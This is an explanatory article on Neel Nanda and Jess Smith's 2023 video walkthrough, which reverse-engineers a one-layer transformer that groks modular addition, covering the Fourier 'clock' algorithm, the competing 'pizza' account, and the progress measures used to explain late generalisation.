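# Neel Nanda's 2023 Video Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition

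## What the walkthrough is and how its model is trained

*A Walkthrough of Reverse-Engineering Modular Addition* (2023) is a series of three coding videos by the AI researchers Neel Nanda and Jess Smith. They train a small neural network on modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. They then work out from the network's internals how it computes the answer, and use that knowledge to study an odd feature of its training. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms encoded in a trained network's weights. When Daniel Filan asked for a definition of the field on his podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda called the question "annoyingly fuzzy" and began by comparing the work to reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled binary.

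The odd feature is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and then, after much more training, abruptly starts to answer unseen cases correctly. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported it in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* (2022). They trained small transformers on several algorithmic tasks and found that accuracy on unseen cases often rose sharply long after accuracy on the training examples had reached 100%. This is surprising because a network that fits its training examples perfectly and fails on everything else seems to have overfitted, and there is no obvious reason why more passes over the same examples should help.

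The videos show a replication of *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues. Two of the paper's five authors code it and talk through each step. Part 1, dated 12 March 2023, covers how the network is trained, part 2 covers the algorithm it learned, and part 3 covers why it groks. Nanda announced the videos in a short post, *Paper Replication Walkthrough*, where he called the format an experiment and asked how useful people found it.

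The series comes with a code notebook, very probably the "Grokking" demo from TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting the insides of transformers. TransformerLens' *Tutorials* describes the demo as light on explanation and recommends pairing it with Nanda's videos. The epochs and losses given below come from the paper and may differ from those on screen, because the walkthrough trains a new network.

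### Who did the original research

Nanda left the AI company Anthropic a few months before the first results came out, as he wrote in *Interlude*, a blog post announcing them. The results appeared in August 2022 in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a long online write-up by Nanda and Lieberum (2022). Nanda admits there that he took up the problem because it caught his interest on holiday and thought of its relevance to AI safety afterwards. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he was running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

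Tom Lieberum found early on that a single-layer transformer, stripped of some standard parts, would still grok, and he noticed that the numbers inside it rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. Nanda followed up that clue, reverse-engineered the weights and devised the two main measures of hidden progress used in part 3 of the walkthrough. Smith ran the experiments across different random seeds (the random starting points of training), architectures and other settings. Lawrence Chan did much of the technical writing and checked how far the findings held for other networks, and Jacob Steinhardt suggested framing the paper around progress measures. Chan and Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley; the other three were independent researchers. Nanda and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose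 organisers listed it as a "top 25% paper".

### The task and the missing 70%

In the paper's version of the task, the network receives three symbols: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign. Both numbers lie between 0 and 112, and the correct output is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. For example, 70 and 50 add up to 120, so the correct output is 7.

The input does not mark these symbols as quantities. The network receives the number 70 as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the position for 70 and zeros everywhere else, so at the start 70 is no closer to 71 than to 3. The output is also a choice among 113 labels. The network must have learned any arithmetic it does during training.

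There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of them (3,830) and tested it on all of the other 8,939, so the test results have no sampling error.

Nanda and Smith give the choice of this fraction its own chapter in part 1. In the paper's experiments, a network trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs memorised them and did not generalise within 40,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With 30% to 50% of the pairs, it grokked, taking longer when it had less data. With 60% or more, it generalised straight away. Nanda and Lieberum's intuition is that a memorised solution becomes more complex as examples are added, while a general rule stays equally complex however many examples it covers. Above some amount of data, the rule is therefore simpler than memorising, and grokking appears when there is slightly more data than that.

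The window shifts with the modulus. With 109 in place of 113, the network behaved in exactly the same way. With 53, which gives a table of only 2,809 entries, it generalised only after a fivefold increase in weight decay (explained below). With 401, grokking did not appear at any fraction tried. The network generalised at once when trained on 30% of the pairs, about 48,000 examples, or on 20%, while at 10% or 5% it memorised the examples and did not go on to generalise. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, trained over a thousand models on a simpler task and reached a similar view that grokking is contingent and disappears when model size, weight decay or the amount of data is slightly off. The 30% in the walkthrough's source paper is therefore a setting that makes grokking easy to see, rather than a typical condition of machine learning.

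### The network

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. The one in the paper has a single layer and processes a question in a few steps.

The network first multiplies the input list for each of the three symbols by the embedding matrix, which gives a vector of 128 numbers. Each input list has a single 1 in it, so this multiplication is the same as looking up a row in a table. The network then adds a second learned vector that marks whether the symbol is first, second or third.

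The next step is attention, the only one that moves information between positions. The network produces its answer at the equals sign, where the vector contains no information about *a* or *b* before attention. Four attention heads bring that information over. Each head gives the three positions weights that add up to one, then copies the weighted average of their linearly transformed vectors to the equals sign.

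The resulting vector goes into a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of 512 simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not, a rule with the name ReLU. Another matrix converts the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers, and the network adds these to the vector that went in. Finally the unembedding matrix turns the total into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. If *x* is the vector at the equals sign after attention, and one leaves out constant terms, the last two steps are

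$$\text{Logits} = W_U\,\bigl(W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x) + x\bigr),$$

where $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are the matrices into and out of the neurons and $W_U$ is the unembedding.

With these dimensions the network has roughly 227,000 adjustable weights, or about sixty for every training example. It has plenty of room to memorise.

The model is deliberately simple, and most of what it leaves out makes it easier to reverse-engineer. Because it has a single layer, its attention heads read directly from the embeddings, not from the output of earlier heads. The third symbol is always the equals sign, so its vector is constant, and the score that a head gives to a number reduces to a table of 113 entries that a researcher can plot.

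Leaving out LayerNorm matters just as much. LayerNorm, a standard component, rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself, which puts a nonlinear operation between one matrix and the next. Without it, neighbouring matrices multiply into one. In particular, $W_U$ and $W_{out}$ combine into a single map from neurons to answers, provided one can ignore the direct path that carries *x* around the neurons. Setting that path to zero did not change accuracy, and it raised the loss nearly fourfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is still tiny.

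The embedding, attention and unembedding steps have no biases (additive constants), so there are fewer terms to track. The embedding and unembedding also don't share weights (they are "untied"), so the network can represent a number differently as an input and as an answer. Because the task is small, an analyst can tabulate any neuron's behaviour over every possible input as a 113 by 113 grid of values, which nobody can do for a language model.

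### Training and what it produces

The network converts its logits into probabilities. Its loss on an example, which is the measure of error used in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over the 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, and complete certainty in the right answer gives a loss of zero. A network that is confident in a wrong answer can have a loss far above 4.73. Train loss is the average over the 3,830 training pairs, and test loss is the average over the remaining pairs.

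The optimiser is the rule that converts the slope of the loss (the gradient) into a change in the weights. The training uses AdamW, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. The learning rate, which governs step size, is 0.001, and the weight decay is 1, a very high value. Weight decay shrinks the weights. With these two settings, it takes 0.1% off every weight at each update, so a weight with no gradient would halve in about 700 updates. The training is "full batch", meaning that every update uses all 3,830 examples, so one epoch is one update and the curves have no noise from random sampling of examples.

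Weight decay eventually favours the general solution. Without it, the paper's one-layer networks did not grok. With less of it, they grokked later. In 2022, Nanda and Lieberum reported that a network with weight decay 0.01 took sixty times as long as one with weight decay 1. Nanda and colleagues write in an appendix to the paper that smaller weight decay slows grokking, but the figures in the same sentence show the opposite, with about 3,000 epochs at weight decay 0.3 and 20,000 at weight decay 3. The 2022 result suggests that the wording is right and the two figures were swapped.

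The main run lasted 40,000 epochs. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low and test loss high. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Four more runs from other random seeds followed the same pattern. In all five, memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later jump varied. The main run originally lasted 50,000 epochs, but Nanda shortened it because at about epoch 43,000 the network began to attend to the equals sign, which it had not done before, and its test loss rose slightly. He had no explanation for this change and judged that it did not matter for understanding the earlier jump in test accuracy.

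Other people have repeated the experiment and got the same shape of curve. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, training accuracy in a run of the same size passed 99% at epoch 136. This is much earlier than epoch 1,400 because a network can get every training answer right long before its loss stops falling. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, a re-run built with TransformerLens, keeps the paper's network, data fraction, learning rate and weight decay but stops at 25,000 epochs. Its test loss fell between epochs 13,300 and 16,600, whereas the fall in the paper's main run began at about 9,400. A viewer who runs the code should expect the same jump, but its timing may differ.

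### The slingshot interlude

Between starting the training run and discussing its results, Nanda and Smith spend almost six minutes on the "slingshot mechanism". Vimal Thilak and colleagues introduced the term in a 2022 paper of that name. They saw networks grok without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation (training rules that favour simpler solutions), and in those runs grokking coincided with large spikes in the loss. They hypothesised that a spike flings the network into a different region of the space of possible weights.

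This matters for a project like the walkthrough because, if grokking needs a violent jump, the search for a mechanism that forms gradually during training is probably misdirected.

Nanda and Lieberum concluded that the spikes were unnecessary and that the spikes in their own runs came largely from a rounding error. Computers commonly store numbers in a format called float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. The next number above 1 that float32 can hold is 1 + 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so adding a much smaller amount to 1 leaves it unchanged.

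This limit affects the loss. The loss on a single example equals log(1 + *x*), where *x* is close to zero when the network is almost certain of the right answer. If *x* is 3 × 10⁻⁸, the true loss is also about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but float32 rounds 1 + *x* to 1, so the computed loss is 0. As a result, log_softmax, the function that does this calculation, cannot return any non-zero loss smaller than 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. A network that has memorised its data for thousands of epochs reaches losses of about this size.

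Nanda attributes the spikes in loss to rounding. An example whose loss rounds to zero also has a gradient that rounds to zero, which is equivalent to dropping it from the training set. Memorisation tends to push the model's outputs to extreme values on pairs outside the training set, since nothing constrains them there, and the same now happens on the dropped examples. This produces a spurious gradient, which the optimiser's running average preserves over many updates, long enough for the loss to spike.

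The remedy is to convert the logits to float64, which has about sixteen significant digits, before calling log_softmax. When Nanda removed that conversion and changed nothing else in his training code, the smooth loss curve became a series of spikes. Nanda and colleagues also report that they could cause slingshots in a one-layer network by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. Because both results come from interventions, they are strong evidence that rounding causes spikes in this setup. Many of the one-layer networks grokked without any slingshots, which is evidence that grokking doesn't require them.

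Neither result refutes Thilak's observation, which concerned training without weight decay. The paper speculates that in those runs the slingshots themselves act as a hidden form of regularisation, in place of weight decay. Nanda also acknowledges that float32 does not explain every spike. When he trained on minibatches (small portions of the data in turn), some spikes remained even in float64, though they were rarer and milder. The paper's two-layer networks also showed pronounced slingshots, which makes their curves harder to interpret.

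The question remained open in later work. Wu (2024), in *The Slingshot Helps With Learning*, found that the weights change more per update during a slingshot than at the start of training, and that the strongest movement towards larger weights happens at the same moment. This fits the picture of a network thrown across weight space fairly well. Wu reasons that this kind of loss never reaches zero, so a network with perfect training accuracy can always lower it by scaling up its weights. That is true in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it stops being true once the loss falls to about 10⁻⁷.

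## How the trained network adds

In part 2 of the walkthrough, Nanda and Smith analyze the trained network. They read the intermediate steps of its calculation from the activations, which are the values inside the network while it processes a question, and some steps directly from the weights. In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda said the first hint came from the embedding. In the comments under a write-up with Lieberum, Nanda wrote that the numbers form a circle along the two directions in which the embedding's trained vectors vary most.

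The rest of the network showed the periodic pattern that Lieberum had noticed. In the paper's main network, the first head's attention to *a* rises and falls 35 times as *a* goes through its 113 values, and the first neuron's output follows a wave of frequency 42. Finding waves in so many places suggested rewriting everything in terms of them.

### Waves as coordinates

A function on the numbers 0 to 112 is a list of 113 values. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of 113 fixed waves: a constant, plus a cosine and a sine for each frequency from 1 to 56. The cosine of frequency *k* is cos(2π*kx*/113), which completes *k* cycles as *x* goes from 0 to 113. Higher frequencies add nothing, because on whole numbers the cosine of frequency 113 − *k* has the same values as the cosine of frequency *k*. The transform is a change of basis, like describing a point on a map with rotated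 axes. It turns the 113 values into 113 coefficients and loses no information.

A single wave is non-zero almost everywhere in the original list but has only one non-zero coefficient in the Fourier basis. If a network calculates with waves, its matrices will therefore have many sizeable entries in the original coordinates and few in the Fourier basis. For a quantity that depends on both *a* and *b*, the analyst applies the transform along both inputs, which expresses it in products of waves such as cos(2π*ka*/113) cos(2π*kb*/113).

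When Nanda and colleagues transformed the embedding, only 6 of the 56 frequencies had an appreciable size. Five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in later parts of the network and are its key frequencies.

### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

For each key frequency *k*, the network arranges the 113 numbers around a circle, with the number *a* at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$ and *P* is 113. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point, just as adding 113 leads back to the same number.

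The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each angle, from which the network has to obtain the cosine and sine of the sum. Call the two angles $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, so that $u+v = w_k(a+b)$. Two standard identities then do this:

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u\,\cos v + \cos u\,\sin v$$

Both require multiplying a function of *a* by a function of *b*. A matrix can only take weighted sums of its inputs, so the attention heads or the neurons must compute the products.

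The network then compares the result with every candidate answer *c*, using a third identity:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This step needs no further multiplication of inputs, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for each candidate *c*, and the output weights can store them. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the key frequencies. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

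For 70 + 50, the right answer is the remainder, 7. On the circle for frequency 14, 70 lies at about 242° and 50 at about 70°. These add up to 312°, which is exactly where 7 lies. 15 lies at 309°, so it scores 0.998 at this frequency, almost as high as the right answer. But on the circle for frequency 35, 7 and 15 are 172° apart. The table gives the cosines for the right answer and two wrong ones, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

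| Frequency | *c* = 7 (correct) | *c* = 15 | *c* = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The strongest wrong answers are 23 and 104, which both score 2.59. (The paper's appendix prints −0.56 where the table has −0.651.)

The example also shows why one frequency is not enough. Because 113 is prime, each frequency only reorders the numbers around the circle, so the right answer always has neighbours 1/113 of a turn away. With a single frequency, the cosine for the right answer is only about 0.0015 higher than for those neighbours. To reach the main network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the correct logit has to lead by roughly 15, so the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 10,000, and weight decay penalises the large weights this would require.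 With five equally weighted frequencies, the lead is 2.41, and a factor of six or seven is enough.

### Where the multiplication happens

An attention head can multiply because its output is a product. It weights the vectors it copies, and both the weights and the vectors depend on the inputs. In the paper's network the heads almost ignore the equals sign, so a head that gives *a* the weight *A* gives *b* the weight 1 − *A*. With *u* and *v* again as the angles of *a* and *b*, Nanda and colleagues found that *A* is close to

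$$\tfrac12 + \alpha\,(\cos u - \cos v)$$

plus a smaller sine term, a form that explains 98% to 99% of the variation in each head. Suppose such a head copies the sine of each number. Leaving out the smaller term, its output is

$$\tfrac12(\sin u + \sin v) + \alpha(\cos u - \cos v)(\sin u - \sin v).$$

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives $-\sin(u+v)$ plus terms that depend on only one of the two numbers, so the head has produced the sine of the sum.

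Only two of the four heads work this way, one for frequency 35 and one for frequency 52, so the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 have to come from the neurons. The other two heads copy nearly the same information as each other, and when one attends more to *a*, the other attends more to *b* by the same amount. Their outputs therefore add up to a plain sum of the two embeddings in all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that these heads compensate for the small embeddings that weight decay encourages.

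### The evidence

The sparse embedding is the weakest evidence. It makes an unstructured lookup table very unlikely, since there is no reason for arbitrary vectors to line up with only 6 of the 56 frequencies. But it shows only how the network represents the numbers, and many procedures could start from the same circles.

The matrix of output weights, which maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits, is very nearly rank 10. It responds almost entirely to ten directions in the neurons' outputs, one cosine and one sine direction for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size, which rules out any substantial route from the neurons to the answer that uses other patterns.

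Nanda and colleagues then measured what the neurons produce along those ten directions. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the largest terms were the two products in the first addition identity. The identity requires their coefficients to have equal sizes and opposite signs, and the measured values were 44.6 for the product of cosines and −43.6 for the product of sines. A single cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance along each direction. The neurons therefore represent the sum of the angles, which the weights alone could not confirm.

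The frequencies also stay largely separate. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial in the waves of a single frequency, with at most two waves multiplied together, explains over 85% of the variance. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 feed almost exclusively into the frequency-14 part of the output. This rules out a calculation that mixes frequencies throughout and in which they only look separate at the end.

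A weighted sum of the five cosines $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explains 95% of the variance in the full table of logits, which has over 1.4 million entries. The fit has five adjustable coefficients.

These are all descriptions, and even a good description could miss what the network depends on. Ablation tests for this directly by removing or replacing part of a computation. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The discarded 5% or so had therefore made the network's answers slightly worse on balance, so it was not a second method that the network relied on.

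In further ablations, replacing the 433 well-described neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the ten output directions halved the loss, and deleting those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability. Nanda and colleagues later turned two of the frequency ablations into measures they could track through training.

The findings held up in the paper's other networks, though not equally well. The four runs from other random seeds each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between runs. Nanda and colleagues conclude that every one of their networks that was trained with weight decay and generalised uses some variant of the algorithm. The evidence for this is much weaker in some networks than in the main one. The cosine formula explained only 64% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 80% of the pairs,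 and 84% to 92% in the two-layer networks.

Some of the main network also remained unexplained. The single-frequency description fits 79 neurons less well, and the sixth frequency in the embedding has no clear use. The largest gap is how the neurons turn their inputs into outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the paper describes the neuron layer's inputs and outputs but doesn't explain this step. A ReLU neuron only sets negative values to zero, and it is not obvious how that could multiply two cosines.

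### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. They found the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which they named the "clock", in networks with ordinary attention. In other networks, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. The heads could then no longer multiply, but these networks still learned to add, seemingly in a different way.

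With fixed attention, the neurons receive the average of the two embeddings. On each circle, that is the midpoint between *a* and *b*:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half the angle of the sum. The neurons double that angle, and the resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

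Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm because the midpoints fill the inside of the circle and each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. Its formula differs from the clock's only in the first factor, which depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are.

That factor is a weakness. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. In the earlier example, 70 and 50 are 172° apart on the frequency-14 circle, so a pizza network would shrink that frequency's contribution to 7% of its full size. Using several circles can compensate for this. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it answered 33% of questions correctly, and with three circles it answered 91%.

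There is good evidence that these networks use the pizza algorithm. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%. The correct logit also varied with the distance between *a* and *b*, as the extra factor predicts, but showed no such pattern in the network with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that blended fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a larger share.

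They also found networks that fitted neither description. Only 34% of their successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, while the others had embeddings that included lines and more complicated curves. Their cutoff for "circular" was strict, so some of the rejected embeddings may have been nearly circular. Even so, the result is evidence that Fourier multiplication is not the inevitable solution to the task.

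Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons in a pizza network double the angle. Clipping a wave at zero leaves a row of humps, and that shape contains a component with twice the original frequency. A single neuron produces this component along with a good deal else. But the neurons for one frequency have phases (starting points of their waves) spread fairly evenly around the circle, and each neuron's output weights have twice the phase of its input. If φ is the phase, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

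$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The unwanted components cancel, leaving the cosine that the algorithm needs. Yip and colleagues used this account to prove limits on the layer's error without running the layer on every input, which is a stricter test of the account than a good fit.

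Later work found the same arrangement in simpler networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons with doubled output phases in two-layer networks without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with suitable waves and random phases give the correct sum with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency.

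### One mechanism or two

If small changes in design lead to different algorithms, what researchers learn from one network may not apply to another. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the difference between clock and pizza is superficial. They found that in both kinds of network, the input to most first-layer neurons, before ReLU, is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency. A clock network should already have multiplied the two waves by that point.

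McCracken and colleagues describe the shared method as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13, for example, together determine its remainder after division by 91. Each remainder leaves a set of possible answers, and only one answer is in both sets. Frequencies rule out answers in a similar way. In the worked example, frequency 14 barely distinguishes 7 from 112, 15, 104 and 23, which are 7's nearest neighbours on that circle, and the other frequencies eliminate them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that trend.

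The products that Nanda and colleagues reported and the sums of waves that Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* can both be true of the same neuron. That paper presents the two descriptions as contradictory, but the groups measured different things. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons after ReLU, which creates product terms from a sum.

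In a companion paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and claim that the clock circuit does not arise naturally in practice. They found that in a clock network Zhong's group had published, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed the same flat disc as in a pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed a similar overlap between the two designs.

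This is strong evidence that clock networks contain a good deal of the pizza algorithm, but it doesn't show that they contain none of the clock algorithm. The theorem behind the claim assumes that neurons receive sums of separate waves, which rules out the clock algorithm, so the claim depends on how closely real networks meet that assumption. According to the paper's appendix, some neurons in networks with learned attention also receive a wave in *a* + *b*, and attention is a weak source of nonlinearity. Zhong and colleagues designed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, which compares how the output responds to changes in each input, still separated the two network designs fairly well.

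The main network of Nanda and colleagues is mixed in this way. Two of its heads multiply, as in the clock, and the neurons handle the remaining frequencies after receiving what is essentially a sum of embeddings, as in the pizza. Its logits resemble a clock's, with a 95% fit to the clock formula, compared with about 81% for a pure pizza network according to a calculation in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026). But clock-like logits don't establish a clock mechanism. Yip and colleagues found that pizza networks use additional waves at twice each key frequency to compensate when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, which brings their logits closer to the clock formula than the pizza formula predicts.

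The number of algorithms therefore depends partly on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. At the level of the procedure, clock and pizza networks share a method, since both place numbers on a few circles and score each candidate by its angle from the sum. They differ in how much of the multiplication the attention heads do, which someone would need to know to predict the effect of removing a head.

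## Why the network generalises late

In Part 3 of the walkthrough, "Why does it grok?", Nanda looks for the finished network's algorithm in weights saved earlier in training. This tests whether grokking is the sudden appearance of the algorithm when test loss falls. If the algorithm appears much earlier, the sudden fall needs another explanation.

The loss curves cannot explain why the network generalises late. A memorised table can reach as low a train loss as a general algorithm, and test loss can be high even when the network contains a working algorithm, because its memorised answers can outweigh the algorithm's output. Nanda and colleagues therefore wanted progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training and reveal progress before the abrupt change in behaviour. Boaz Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2022, working from theory. Nanda's group derived their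 measures from the reverse-engineered network.

### Restricted and excluded loss

To compute either measure, the analyst first runs a saved copy of the network on all 12,769 pairs, which gives a 113 by 113 table of logits for each candidate answer. After a Fourier transform along both inputs, the algorithm's share of each table consists of twenty terms, four products of waves at each of the five key frequencies. These products make up the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$.

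To calculate restricted loss, the analyst sets everything except those twenty terms and the constant to zero, transforms back and computes the loss. To calculate excluded loss, they remove only the key-frequency terms and compute the loss on just the training pairs.

Memorising a table of answers doesn't depend on the key frequencies in particular, so the logits of a network that does this should spread over thousands of Fourier terms. Deleting the few key-frequency terms barely changes the output, and excluded loss stays close to train loss. Keeping only those terms removes nearly everything the network has learned, so restricted loss is high. If the network relies on the algorithm instead, excluded loss is high and restricted loss is low.

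An invented example shows how restricted and excluded loss can reveal an algorithm that test loss does not. Suppose the algorithm puts the right answer's logit 5 points above every other, and the memorised part adds 10 points to a single answer. On a training pair, that answer is the right one, and the loss is about 0.00003. On an unseen pair, it is an arbitrary wrong answer, whose logit ends up 5 points above the right one's. The loss is then 5.0, worse than giving every answer equal probability. Restricted loss is computed without the memorised part and is 0.56 on both pairs. Excluded loss is computed without the algorithm and is 0.005 on the training pair, about 150 times the ordinary loss.

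### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues plotted these measures for the main network, along with the sum of its squared weights, and divided the run into three phases.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train loss | falls | flat | low |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls with train loss | rises | levels off |
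| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Squared weights | rise | fall smoothly | fall sharply |

During memorisation the network does not use the key frequencies. For the next 8,000 epochs the ordinary loss curves are almost flat, while excluded loss rises steadily. The network still gets the training pairs right, but it relies more and more on the algorithm to do so.

Other evidence supports this explanation. By epoch 7,000, Nanda and Lieberum could already see the embedding concentrating on a few frequencies. Accuracy computed from the key frequencies alone also improved before the network had removed the other components of its logits. The four runs with other random seeds went through the same phases.

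The sudden fall in test loss therefore comes after the network has learned to add, as weight decay removes the memorised answers that were spoiling the output on unseen pairs. The evidence for this cleanup is that the weights shrink fastest in this phase and the embedding and output weights become much more concentrated on a few frequencies. Chan tracked this concentration with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

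These results also count against Beren Millidge's earlier suggestion that a network which fits its training data drifts at random among equally good settings of the weights until it finds one that generalises. If the network found that setting by chance, there would be no sign of progress beforehand, but excluded loss rises smoothly for thousands of epochs before the network generalises.

### What changed after 2022

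Nanda and Lieberum had described the same training run differently in August 2022. They listed five overlapping stages: memorisation up to epoch 1,000, interpolation from 1,000 to 9,000, generalisation from 8,000 to 12,000, "cleaning up noise" from 9,000 to 13,000, and stability from then on. The generalisation stage was a sudden fall in "trig loss", their original name for what is essentially restricted loss. They computed it on both training and test pairs and got almost identical curves, which is good evidence that the measure does not reflect memorised answers.

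In that version, the circuit developed abruptly and test loss followed slightly later. The 2023 paper has no separate generalisation stage and places the circuit's formation before epoch 9,400. The accounts differ partly in emphasis, since restricted loss starts falling long before test loss does, and its curve then bends at about the point where grokking begins. The algorithm was in place early, as the paper reports, but was still gaining strength during cleanup.

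The definition of excluded loss changed more. The 2022 version removed only one frequency. The algorithm could still use the other four, so this understated how much the network relied on it. The paper's version removes all the key frequencies at once. The single-frequency curves are now in an appendix and show the same gradual shift.

The explanation for late generalisation changed the most. Nanda and Lieberum's main claim in 2022 was that grokking is about phase changes, short stretches of training in which a network rapidly acquires a skill. They trained a transformer on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step. It learned in a series of jumps, one for each digit of the answer, and because it almost never saw an example twice, train and test loss coincided. When they restricted it to 700 examples, it grokked. They also found grokking on two other toy tasks with 512 examples.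 They proposed that grokking occurs when a task has a phase change and the network is trained with some regularisation and only just enough data to favour the general solution.

Nanda and his co-authors thought phase changes happen because the parts of a circuit are useful only together. Waves in the embedding don't lower the loss until the neurons combine them and the output weights turn the result into logits. So each part gets only a small gradient at first, and the gradient grows as the other parts improve. They assumed that memorising comes first because it needs no such coordination.

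This doesn't explain how the parts first form. Nanda and Lieberum's best guess was that the random starting weights already contain rough fragments of the circuit. Eric Michaud found some support for this. When the untrained embedding is projected onto the two directions that later hold a circle, it already looks somewhat circular. Nanda conceded that the evidence was fairly weak. In the paper, this explanation appears in an appendix labelled as speculation, and the main argument is based on the three measured phases.

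### Weight decay and the amount of data

After a network has memorised its examples, larger weights still lower its train loss, but weight decay favours smaller ones, and the two effects eventually balance. Nanda and colleagues argue that the general algorithm reaches any given train loss with smaller weights than memorisation does, because it uses the same few waves for all 3,830 examples. Moving towards that algorithm while train loss stays constant therefore reduces the total penalty.

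In the comments under the 2022 write-up, Daniel Kokotajlo questioned whether such a shift could begin, because strengthening a barely working circuit adds weight, and the network can't cut back its memorised answers until the circuit is ready to replace them. Nanda replied that the two changes seemed to happen simultaneously, which surprised him, and that he had not investigated enough to be confident. The curves support this, since train loss stays flat throughout circuit formation while excluded loss rises and the weights shrink, as one would expect if memorisation fades while the circuit grows.

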